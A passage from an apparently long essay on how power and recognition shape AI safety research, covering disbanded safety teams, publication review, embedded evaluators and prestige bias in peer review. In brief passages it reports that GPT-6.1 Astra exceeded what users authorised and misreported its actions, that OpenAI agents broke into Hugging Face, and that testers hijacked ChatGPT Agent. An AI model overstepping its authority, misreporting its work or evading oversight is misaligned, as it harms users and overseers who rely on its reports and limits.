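Leike resigned two days after Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024), also in Fortune, cites a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the work into its broader research. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future ones safe.

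In August 2024 Altman reaffirmed a pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The pledge is easier to keep in that form because it covers safety work in general, which presumably includes testing products before launch. By then there was also no Superalignment team to claim a share.

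### How much compute researchers need

The Superalignment team wanted to experiment on some of the largest models in the world, so its shortage of compute doesn't show that compute is what most AI safety researchers lack. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews studies of AI research as a whole that found a large "compute divide" between universities and companies. Companies also have big private datasets, and about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight to companies. Houssard's own analysis covers about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI. Teams that mixed academics and company researchers did better than purely academic ones, with both their papers and their code. But a company partner may bring engineers, data and a famous name as well as processors, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of compute.

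A job at an AI company doesn't guarantee much compute or model access. Transformer reports that some employees have little more access than academics do. Betley's group discovered emergent misalignment without any special access. How much a researcher needs depends on the research question. People who want to compare several ways of training a large model from scratch will run out of compute first, because each method takes another training run.

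### Hiring, reassigning and closing teams

Someone who can hire decides which questions several other people work on. Laboratories have an advantage over universities in hiring because they pay more. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. But the leader of a safety team can hire only as long as executives want the team to exist.

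OpenAI has closed at least one other such team since Superalignment. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports that the company dissolved a six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The team's task was to turn safety principles into daily practice. Intelligibberish is a small website and not a strong source. Executives can also change what a team studies. Google DeepMind announced a partial retreat from mechanistic interpretability in the week that Transformer published its article. This was presumably unwelcome to researchers who had spent years learning to do that work.

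Researchers who disagree with such decisions can try to persuade their managers or, if that fails, leave. Fortune (2024) names eight who left OpenAI in the months after Leike and Sutskever, including another co-founder, John Schulman. None of these departures is known to have reversed a decision. The staff's rebellion in November 2023 did reverse one, probably because so many people took part at once and the company could not have replaced them.

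The remaining safety teams do varied jobs, many of them close to the product. In an update on its voluntary commitments before the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecast and measured dangerous capabilities, other teams that did safety and alignment research, and platform safety teams that wrote the rules for users and acted against those who broke them. At Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish leads much of the safety work, as he says in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

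McCandlish is also Anthropic's chief architect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A head of safety who also holds that job should find it easier to get resources than Leike did, but has more of a stake in the models' success.

Outsiders would learn more from these teams' compute budgets than from their names, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute among the subjects that can be too commercially sensitive to make public. Researchers considering a job on a safety team would do well to ask about its compute budget at the interview.

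### Approving publication

A researcher can't earn peer recognition for a paper that her employer won't let her publish. Transformer reports that in about 2022, as they started selling products, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began tightening control over what staff could publish. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. He said the review affected which projects people chose, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that may never be published. A former researcher, possibly the same person, said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

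This testimony comes from one or two anonymous people, and not everyone had the same experience. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he doubted that he would be now. OpenAI also published its 2025 research on emergent misalignment, which confirmed an embarrassing discovery about its own model. Outsiders can't count the papers that were held back or never written.

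The confidentiality and publication terms that OpenAI explained in a post on external testing apply to outside testers, not to its own researchers. A company has good reasons to review its researchers' papers, since a paper on how to get around a model's safeguards could help criminals, and details of training could help a competitor. The former employee complained that reviewers worried about the company's image. If he is right, a communications officer with no scientific standing could keep a sound result from the people competent to judge it.

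Until 2024, OpenAI's control extended to former employees. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused or broke it. Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and had never taken back anyone's shares. According to The Decoder, he later said that OpenAI had removed the clauses in May 2024. While they were in force, some of the people best informed about OpenAI's research risked losing what could be a large part of their savings if they criticised it.

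### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised and did not always tell them accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points and that safety always involves a trade-off.

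Safety researchers supplied the evidence for OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and their boss, Jain, publicly explained the reasons. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI dropped the launch after researchers flagged problematic behaviour in testing. The model had improved in some ways, and gave up less often when a task got hard. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

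The press attributes the decision to "OpenAI". Jain may have had the authority to block the release, or may have advised Altman, who then decided. The two arrangements would have looked the same from outside here, because there was no public sign of disagreement. They would differ if the head of safety opposed a release that the chief executive wanted.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful that month. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman had just endorsed a call for slower development, and the company had recently paused some training. Shelving the model was also less of a sacrifice than it might have been. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, with others due soon. The decision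 shows that bad results on safety tests can help stop a release. It would be stronger evidence of the safety staff's power if the company had badly needed the product.

Written rules can limit executives too, though the company usually writes them. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would continue to develop a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or below. Its later governance framework, which takes account of Californian and European law, applies to models in public use, and to internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. This leaves a gap for models that are dangerous before release, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

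OpenAI's executives formally answer to its non-profit on safety and security decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that state attorneys general secured commitments to this effect when the company restructured. But the group also lists choices that employees made around the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test a model of unknown ability, whether to supervise it and how soon to start again. A board that meets every few weeks can't make choices like these, and may not hear of them until something goes wrong. Courts get involved even later. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the attack, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

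### Grantmakers and state testers

Outside the laboratories, the people with the most power over AI safety research are probably those who pay for it. Transformer reports that between January 2024 and its article in late 2025, Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to groups and individuals working on the arrival of transformative AI. Its staff can pay for ten researchers for two years, or decide that a whole approach isn't worth funding. An applicant they reject has few other donors to try, and federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research. But grantmakers can't give anyone the weights of an unreleased model, so a researcher whose salary is secured for three years may still depend on a laboratory for a model to study.

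State institutes are in a similar position, despite having a government behind them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's testing agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute as voluntary. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. CAISI staff then found two security flaws in the released system. They first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other websites.

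OpenAI told this story to show that the partnership works well, and it does show that outsiders with good access can find flaws the company missed. But a tester with a voluntary agreement can only report a flaw and hope the company acts on it. If the company stopped sharing models early, the testers would have to wait for the public release.

### METR's investigations

METR probably has more access than any other outside evaluator. According to Scripps News, it takes no payment for its evaluations, though laboratories do let it use their models for free. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

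ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that outside evaluators also worked with OpenAI on an investigation after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. Hugging Face could describe what the agents had done to its systems, but an investigator needed records that OpenAI held for evidence of why they had done it.

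METR's study of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how a company can give an evaluator extraordinary access and still control what everyone else sees. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers speed up, which would make the risks worse.

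That argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep its methods secret would also make it. Researchers outside METR can't tell which motive mattered more. Because they can't see the data, they have to decide whether to believe the conclusion based mostly on METR's record.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both had begun to do so by December, and Anthropic had gone further.

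Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive such access. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies were seeking a good deal of control over what evaluators could publish. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in this tier and was reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and much more access.

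OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

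The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported by NDTV, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. The sources for Apollo's terms are Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
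|---|---|---|
| People | Six, with company hardware and office space | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, with some code, training data and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can restrict access for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
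| Redactions | Narrowly defined; no veto over findings | Confidential material, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

Apollo's conversations with employees come with further conditions. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

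Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. She also thought only two of them were really allowed to talk to employees, who can raise things an investigator hasn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

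It is too early to judge the results. McCandlish said that METR's November study of Anthropic began well before the new programme and was separate from it. Nobody had announced a starting date for Apollo's project when The Geek reported on it.

The companies can also reduce this access or let it lapse. They choose their evaluators, and they made these commitments voluntarily. Apollo's placement ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to another. Anthropic considers evaluators independent only if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it could hardly do this work if the laboratories denied it access.

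Evaluators can tell the public about a restriction, and the agreements with METR and Apollo protect their right to do so. Whether a company minds will depend on the evaluator's reputation. If METR said that Anthropic had hidden something important, journalists and other researchers would listen because they already respect its work, but they could ignore the same complaint from an unknown evaluator.

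## How recognition and posts are exchanged

Anthropic probably would not have given METR's evaluators employee-level access if nobody had respected their earlier work. Individual researchers make a similar exchange when a good paper gets them a job. Bourdieu expected people to convert posts into scientific authority faster than they convert authority into posts, at least in fields with little autonomy. Social scientists have since measured parts of the exchange in both directions, but only for AI research as a whole or for other sciences. No known study measures it for AI safety, so applying their figures to safety researchers is extrapolation.

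### From papers to jobs

Hiring managers can't watch an applicant do research for two years, so they look at the applicant's finished work. Industry advertisements for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026, *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*). AI safety teams presumably want much the same, plus a reference from someone they trust, but there is little evidence on their criteria beyond what MATS has published about its own selection.

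Miserocchi and her co-authors followed the careers of about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. They counted Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM as top firms. Each AI paper that a doctoral student published before graduating was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the chance of starting at one of these firms, an increase of about 9 per cent relative to the average chance. Doctoral graduates with AI papers were slightly less likely than others to start on the tenure track. Papers in other areas of computer science followed the more traditional pattern and were associated with academic jobs.

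These correlations don't show that the papers got anyone hired. A student who has always wanted to work at Google might write AI papers for that reason. To get closer to cause and effect, Miserocchi and colleagues studied submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which publishes rejected submissions along with the referees' reports. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10. ICLR accepted more than 80 per cent of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, acceptance depended a good deal on which editor an author happened to get. NeurIPS once sent some papers through two separate committees, and the second rejected 60 per cent of the papers the first had accepted.

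This kind of luck helps economists measure the effect of acceptance because authors with equally good papers get different results. The study covered about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. To measure moves into the six firms, it excluded anyone who already worked at one. It compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors with similar referee scores, education and job histories. Acceptance raised an author's chance of working at one of these firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Students and postdocs gained the most, 9.4 points by the third year, while established academics gained about 2.

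Having a paper accepted may help researchers partly by giving them a chance to talk to employers. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, and get a booth where they can meet authors. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted became about one percentage point more likely to join one of the smaller sponsors within a year. They were no more likely to join companies that had sponsored the conference only the year before or the year after, so it seems to matter which companies were there that year.

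Acceptance also affected men's and women's careers differently. Among students and postdocs, it made men more likely to join one of the six firms but no more likely to get tenure-track jobs. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track after a year or two, with no lasting change in their chance of joining a top firm. The estimates for women are less precise because the sample included only 728 women, compared with 2,354 men, and the study can't show whether the women preferred universities or the companies preferred men.

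The study is also a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. Even after the weighting, the accepted papers had average scores slightly higher (by 0.38 of a point) than the rejected papers they were compared with, so some of the effect could reflect better work. The six firms do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the hiring took place before ChatGPT was released.

### The hundredfold claim

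According to a much larger figure in circulation, highly cited young AI researchers are 100 times more likely to move to industry, though people who repeat this claim often leave out the comparison group. The figure appears in an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders in *Nature*, reproduced on Schneier on Security as *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Their source is *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, which uses OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers. Schneier and Sanders put the study's sample at nearly seven million papers, but accounts of its size differ.

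According to the essay, the study used a statistical model to compare a researcher who was about five years into a career and among the most cited with a ten-year veteran who had an average number of citations. In the model, the first was 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year. The two also differ in age, however, and younger people change jobs more readily whatever their record. Comparing two five-year researchers, one highly cited and one not, would better isolate the effect of citations and would presumably give a smaller ratio.

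The ratio also doesn't show how many people move. If, hypothetically, one average veteran in 5,000 left for industry each year, a rate a hundred times higher would be one in 50, and 49 out of 50 young stars would still be at their universities a year later. OpenAlex catalogues publications, so it is a poor source for finding people who joined a company and stopped publishing.

The direction of the finding is easier to believe than its size. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that researchers whose work had more impact were more likely to move. The ICLR results are consistent with this. But a student wondering whether one more conference paper is worth the effort will learn more from a gain of a few percentage points than from the hundredfold ratio, which compares her with someone in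 a different position.

### What researchers give up

A researcher who takes a laboratory job can lose some of the recognition that got her the job. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who moved to the six firms with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing about 57 per cent less a year than expected from the academics' record. The drop was 46 per cent for AI papers and 65 per cent for other papers. Some of them may have published unusually fast before the move in the hope that a company would notice, in which case the real drop is smaller.

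Researchers evidently mind being forbidden to publish, because they accept less money to avoid it. Schneier on Security mentions studies in which industry jobs that allowed publication attracted people at salaries roughly 20 per cent lower than comparable jobs that forbade it. This is about as close as anyone has come to putting a price on peer recognition. The figure is an average, though, and may not apply to people with very large offers, such as the researcher in the same essay to whom Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years.

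Studies differ on the quality of what researchers publish after moving. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that their work tends to become less novel and have less impact, and the 2021 study found that they gained citations only temporarily. Miserocchi's group found that people who moved to the six firms were less likely to produce any cited work, but relatively more likely to produce an AI paper in the top tenth for citations. These results may be compatible, because a company could stop a researcher from publishing minor papers and still help her write a widely cited one. That might suit a safety researcher who wants colleagues' respect, but she would depend on the company to approve the paper.

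### From posts to recognition

A paper from a famous laboratory might win more recognition than one from elsewhere for three ordinary reasons. The laboratory's computers, engineers and models may have made the work better. Readers may rate the same work more highly because of where it came from. Or the laboratory may have hired someone who would have written an equally good paper anywhere. All three lead to more citations, so citation counts can't be used to distinguish between them.

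The sociologist Robert Merton named the second possibility the Matthew effect in 1968, as *The social structure of science* recounts, after the Gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. Merton was also interested in those who just miss out. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so someone who deserves a forty-first is always left out. That person is hardly worse than the member in the fortieth seat but has far lower standing. Researchers who want to measure the value of a name therefore look for someone who just missed out to compare with the winner, or for a way to show people the same work without the name.

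### A conference that hid half the names

In 2017, the organisers of WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, hid authors' names and institutions from a random half of their reviewers (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*). Almost all of the 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see this information and two who couldn't. The organisers used the scores from the reviewers who couldn't see it as a measure of each paper's quality, and checked whether the other reviewers favoured well-known authors more than that quality would justify.

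Reviewers who could see authors' names favoured papers from well-known companies, famous authors and top universities. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 2.10 for a paper with an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, by 1.63 for one with a famous author (at least 100 publications and three earlier WSDM papers), and by 1.58 for one from a top 50 university. A company paper's chance of a favourable review would rise from 25 per cent to about 41 per cent, or from 50 per cent to about 68 per cent. This advantage was as large as the effect of a 0.92 standard deviation increase in the paper's measured quality.

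The margins of error overlap too much to conclude that working for a famous company helps more than being famous. The names changed which papers reviewers favoured, but average scores were about the same in both groups.

The experiment measured quality imprecisely. When two reviewers scored the same paper without seeing the names, their scores had a correlation of only 0.38. If company papers were really a little better, two such noisy scores would pick up only part of the difference, and the rest would look like favouritism. *The role of author identities in peer review* mentions that other researchers have published concerns about the design and methods. Reviewers were randomly assigned to the two groups, but they chose which papers to bid for, so which members of a group read a given paper was not random. Those who saw names bid for 22 per cent fewer papers and leaned towards top institutions.

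Other features of the design could have hidden part of the effect. Even reviewers who could look up the authors' names saw none on the papers themselves, and some of the other reviewers may have guessed who the authors were. The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers and the organisers made their decisions, so nobody knows how many acceptances the names changed. Two of the study's three authors worked at Google, which makes it unlikely that they exaggerated an advantage for Google's papers out of self-interest.

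A simpler test is to send every reviewer the same paper. Tomkins and colleagues describe such a test by Okike and others, who wrote a fake study of communication in operating theatres and listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. An orthopaedics journal helped them get 119 reviews. Reviewers who could see the two names were significantly more favourable than those who could not. The paper's quality can't explain the difference because everyone reviewed the same paper, but the test used only one paper.

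The wider evidence is mixed. *The present and future of peer review* cites a similar bias towards prestigious universities in the review of medical conference abstracts. But *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. Information Matters' *Does Double-Blind Peer Review Reduce Bias* (2022) reports a study in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than one would hope. Reviewers in that study also disagreed more when they couldn't see the names. This doesn't necessarily favour showing names, because reviewers who all rely on the same famous name will agree even if it is misleading.

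### Papers that were already finished

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, a working paper that *Management Science* published in revised form in 2014, studied biologists and medical researchers who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity. The appointment is a great honour and also brings money, so a scientist's later papers might well improve. Azoulay's team therefore looked only at papers the scientists had published before the appointment, because the money could not have improved those.

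The researchers matched each of these papers with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender but wasn't chosen. The two papers in each pair had been cited at almost the same rate. If the winner's paper was then cited more often than its match, its quality couldn't be the reason, because the paper hadn't changed. Grant's *The HHMI Bump* reports a final sample of more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators and an equal number of matches.

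After the appointment, the winners' papers received 12 per cent more citations than expected, for example 56 instead of 50. Azoulay told MIT News, in *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, that the effect was not "overwhelming". It was also short-lived, and it was strongest for papers published shortly before the appointment. A cruder analysis, which adjusted for the quality of the scientist but not of the individual paper, gave a much larger effect. Comparisons between the citations of laboratory researchers and those of outsiders can therefore overstate the effect of the laboratory's name, even if they adjust for how good the researchers are.

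The boost was larger than average for papers in less prominent journals, for papers in new areas of science or that combined several fields, and for scientists who were less well known when they were chosen. In such cases readers have less other evidence of quality, so the author's name is more informative. AI safety is a new area that combines several fields, and much of its work appears outside journals, so one would expect a laboratory's name to matter more there than it did in biology. That is an inference from theory and from the life sciences, however, and it would be a mistake to apply the 12 per cent figure to AI safety.

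Citations are also an imperfect measure of esteem. A newly appointed investigator gives more talks and meets more people, some of whom will then read her old papers. They may cite her because they have now noticed the work, without thinking any better of it because of her appointment. Azoulay and colleagues describe a study by Simcoe and Waguespack that shows how much being noticed matters. In proposals for internet standards, the abbreviation "et al." sometimes happened to hide an author's name. When it hid a prominent name, people were less likely to download the proposal and so be able to judge its quality.

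### An invented comparison

Imagine that a safety conference runs the WSDM experiment with a ten-point scale. All the scores here are invented.

| | Names hidden | Names shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory papers | 6.5 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| Outside papers | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Laboratory's lead | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Reviewers scored laboratory papers 1.3 points higher than other papers when they knew where the work came from, but only 0.5 points higher when names were hidden. The other 0.8 points, more than half of the lead, are due to the name.

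Some of the 0.8 may reflect reasonable trust rather than prejudice. A reviewer might know from experience that the laboratory tests its code carefully, and so trust its results more than a stranger's. But the outside group may have been just as careful, and it will still be at a disadvantage.

The source of the 0.5 is much harder to identify. The laboratory may have given its researchers better tools, or it may have hired people who already wrote papers that merited a 6.5. It might also have kept its weaker papers from reaching the conference, since laboratories review what their staff submit. We can't distinguish these explanations by hiding the names, because the reviewers saw only finished papers.

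Even comparing the researchers' papers from before and after they were hired wouldn't show whether the laboratory improved their work. If their papers had averaged 6.0 before and 6.5 afterwards, the laboratory's resources could explain the rise, but young researchers often improve by half a point in two years wherever they work, and a laboratory that hires well will choose the ones who are improving fastest. One would also need to know how the applicants it nearly hired did over the same two years.

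### Five careers

The table shows these exchanges in the careers of five well-known people in AI safety, four of whom have worked at frontier laboratories.

| | Some recognised work | Main posts |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Training AI from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI; founder of the Alignment Research Center (2021); US AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Jan Leike | The same 2017 paper | DeepMind; OpenAI (2021); Anthropic (2024) |
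| Jacob Hilton | How training goes wrong when a model optimises an imperfect stand-in for human approval (2022) | OpenAI (2018–2023); Alignment Research Center |
| Neel Nanda | How a small network learned to do modular arithmetic (2023) | Anthropic; independent research; Google DeepMind |
| Owain Evans | A test of whether models repeat common falsehoods (2021); emergent misalignment (2025) | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Truthful AI |

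Leike's case is the clearest example of what a researcher loses by resigning. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he lost his team and any claim on the compute it had been promised. He kept his reputation, and Anthropic hired him before the end of the month to lead similar research. He could therefore exchange his peer recognition for a new post at a competitor faster than Bourdieu would have expected, partly because only a few companies in the world can offer such a post and they compete for the same people.

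Christiano left OpenAI in early 2021 to found a non-profit. He gave up a position at a company that trained frontier models, though he needed such a position less than most researchers because his work was theoretical. His standing still got his organisation some access. OpenAI let the non-profit's evaluation team, which later became METR, test GPT-4 before its release. In 2024 the American government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute, the forerunner of CAISI. He had therefore converted recognition into a government post three years after leaving OpenAI. But he published his best-known paper while he worked there, so some of that recognition may have been due to the company's reputation.

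Hilton signed OpenAI's non-criticism agreement when he left in 2023, and explained publicly the following year that he had done so to keep his shares. He still knew how the company worked, but for about a year he couldn't freely say what he thought of it. A professor who changes universities, by contrast, can usually criticize the old one freely.

Nanda worked at Anthropic before becoming an independent researcher. He and his co-authors then worked out how a tiny network did addition, which took patience and very little compute. Google DeepMind then hired him, and he came to lead its mechanistic interpretability team. His research seems to have led to the job, but he had also learned the subject at a frontier laboratory and could put its name on his CV. It isn't clear that an unknown student with the same result would have got the same job.

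Evans is the one who became prominent outside the laboratories. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, but his work continued, and in 2025 his group at Truthful AI discovered emergent misalignment without special access. He still has some institutional power, because he leads an organisation and can hire. He also benefits from the Matthew effect, whether he wants to or not, as shown by how Astral Codex Ten credited Betley's paper.

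All five kept their colleagues' esteem when they changed jobs, which fits Bourdieu's view that recognition belongs to a person and power to a post. But they are a poor sample, because they are on the list for still being well known, and a researcher who lost her reputation when she left a laboratory would be much harder to think of. The five cases are also not independent. Christiano and Leike wrote their best-known paper together, Hilton went to work for the organisation Christiano had founded, and Hilton co-authored Evans's 2021 paper.

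Each of them also changed several things at once. Leike moved to Anthropic while public interest in AI safety was growing quickly and just after a very public resignation, so any of these could have caused a rise in citations to his old papers. Azoulay's method could help separate these causes by using the finalists a laboratory turned down as the comparison group. The laboratories know who their finalists were but don't publish the list.

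## Who sets the standard for good safety research

Referees may judge researchers' work more favorably because of their laboratory's name. The laboratory's managers would benefit much more if other researchers came to believe that good safety research means the kind only large laboratories can do.

In a 1991 article, Bourdieu argues that people who come to head large scientific organisations have to promote a definition of research that requires such organisations, with their money, advanced equipment and large staff. His example comes from social science, where the preferred method was to survey a large random sample, analyse it statistically and present the results formally. By that standard, a sociologist's two-year study of the families on one housing estate would be considered anecdotal.

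In Bourdieu's account, scientists develop a feel for which subjects will reward their effort, and they can experience an advantageous change of direction as a sincere change of mind. He therefore doesn't accuse these people of cynicism. A director who has spent ten years raising money for surveys, for example, probably believes in surveys.

Directors can steer research by changing the rewards, so they rarely need to forbid other kinds. According to Bourdieu, dominant scientists give a subject prestige by investing in it. Suppose a frontier laboratory hires thirty people to study one question. A doctoral student who chooses the same question gains thirty informed readers and a possible employer, which she would not have if she chose a question no laboratory had taken up. Ten years later, the popular question has better tools and more papers, and many referees studied it as students.

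Control of compute could similarly give people scientific authority. If laboratories regularly publish results on the largest models, referees and hiring committees may start to expect them and treat the same result on a small model as a pilot study. Managers who allocate compute would then influence what counts as a finding, even if they have never reviewed a paper.

### Why mechanistic interpretability became popular

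Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin's introduction to his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Neel Nanda. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks it has received too much attention. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that this attention should depend on the subject's track record and not primarily on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers".

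They make this remark in passing near the end of their article for the website AI Frontiers, and give no evidence for it. There is a little circumstantial evidence elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in April 2025 calling for more of this research. Transformer also quotes a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some academics had taken it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

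Most of the article is a technical argument that doesn't depend on anything about Anthropic. Hendrycks and Hiscott think large models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind would have to leave out most of the detail, including the unusual cases where safety problems often arise.

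Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the results have been poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the task's format. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into a small number of meaningful patterns, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

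Defenders of the research also have scientific reasons. Amodei argues that people can't use opaque models where the law requires an explanation for a decision, and that they learn little biology from models that predict protein sequences in ways nobody understands. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, responds to the argument that neural networks are too complex to understand. It argues that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. The comparison is encouraging, though safety researchers expect to have much less time than the centuries biologists have had.

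The research also has support well beyond Anthropic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out a research agenda written by people at Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and several other places, as well as Anthropic. Hendrycks's explanation is plausible for some of the non-profits, since their funders overlap, but a Harvard professor doesn't need Anthropic's approval to choose a subject.

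Hendrycks recommends representation engineering, an approach he helped develop that looks at patterns across many neurons. By Bourdieu's argument, he too is promoting the standard that suits his own work. This doesn't make his technical case wrong, any more than Amodei's position makes interpretability worthless.

### DeepMind's partial change of direction

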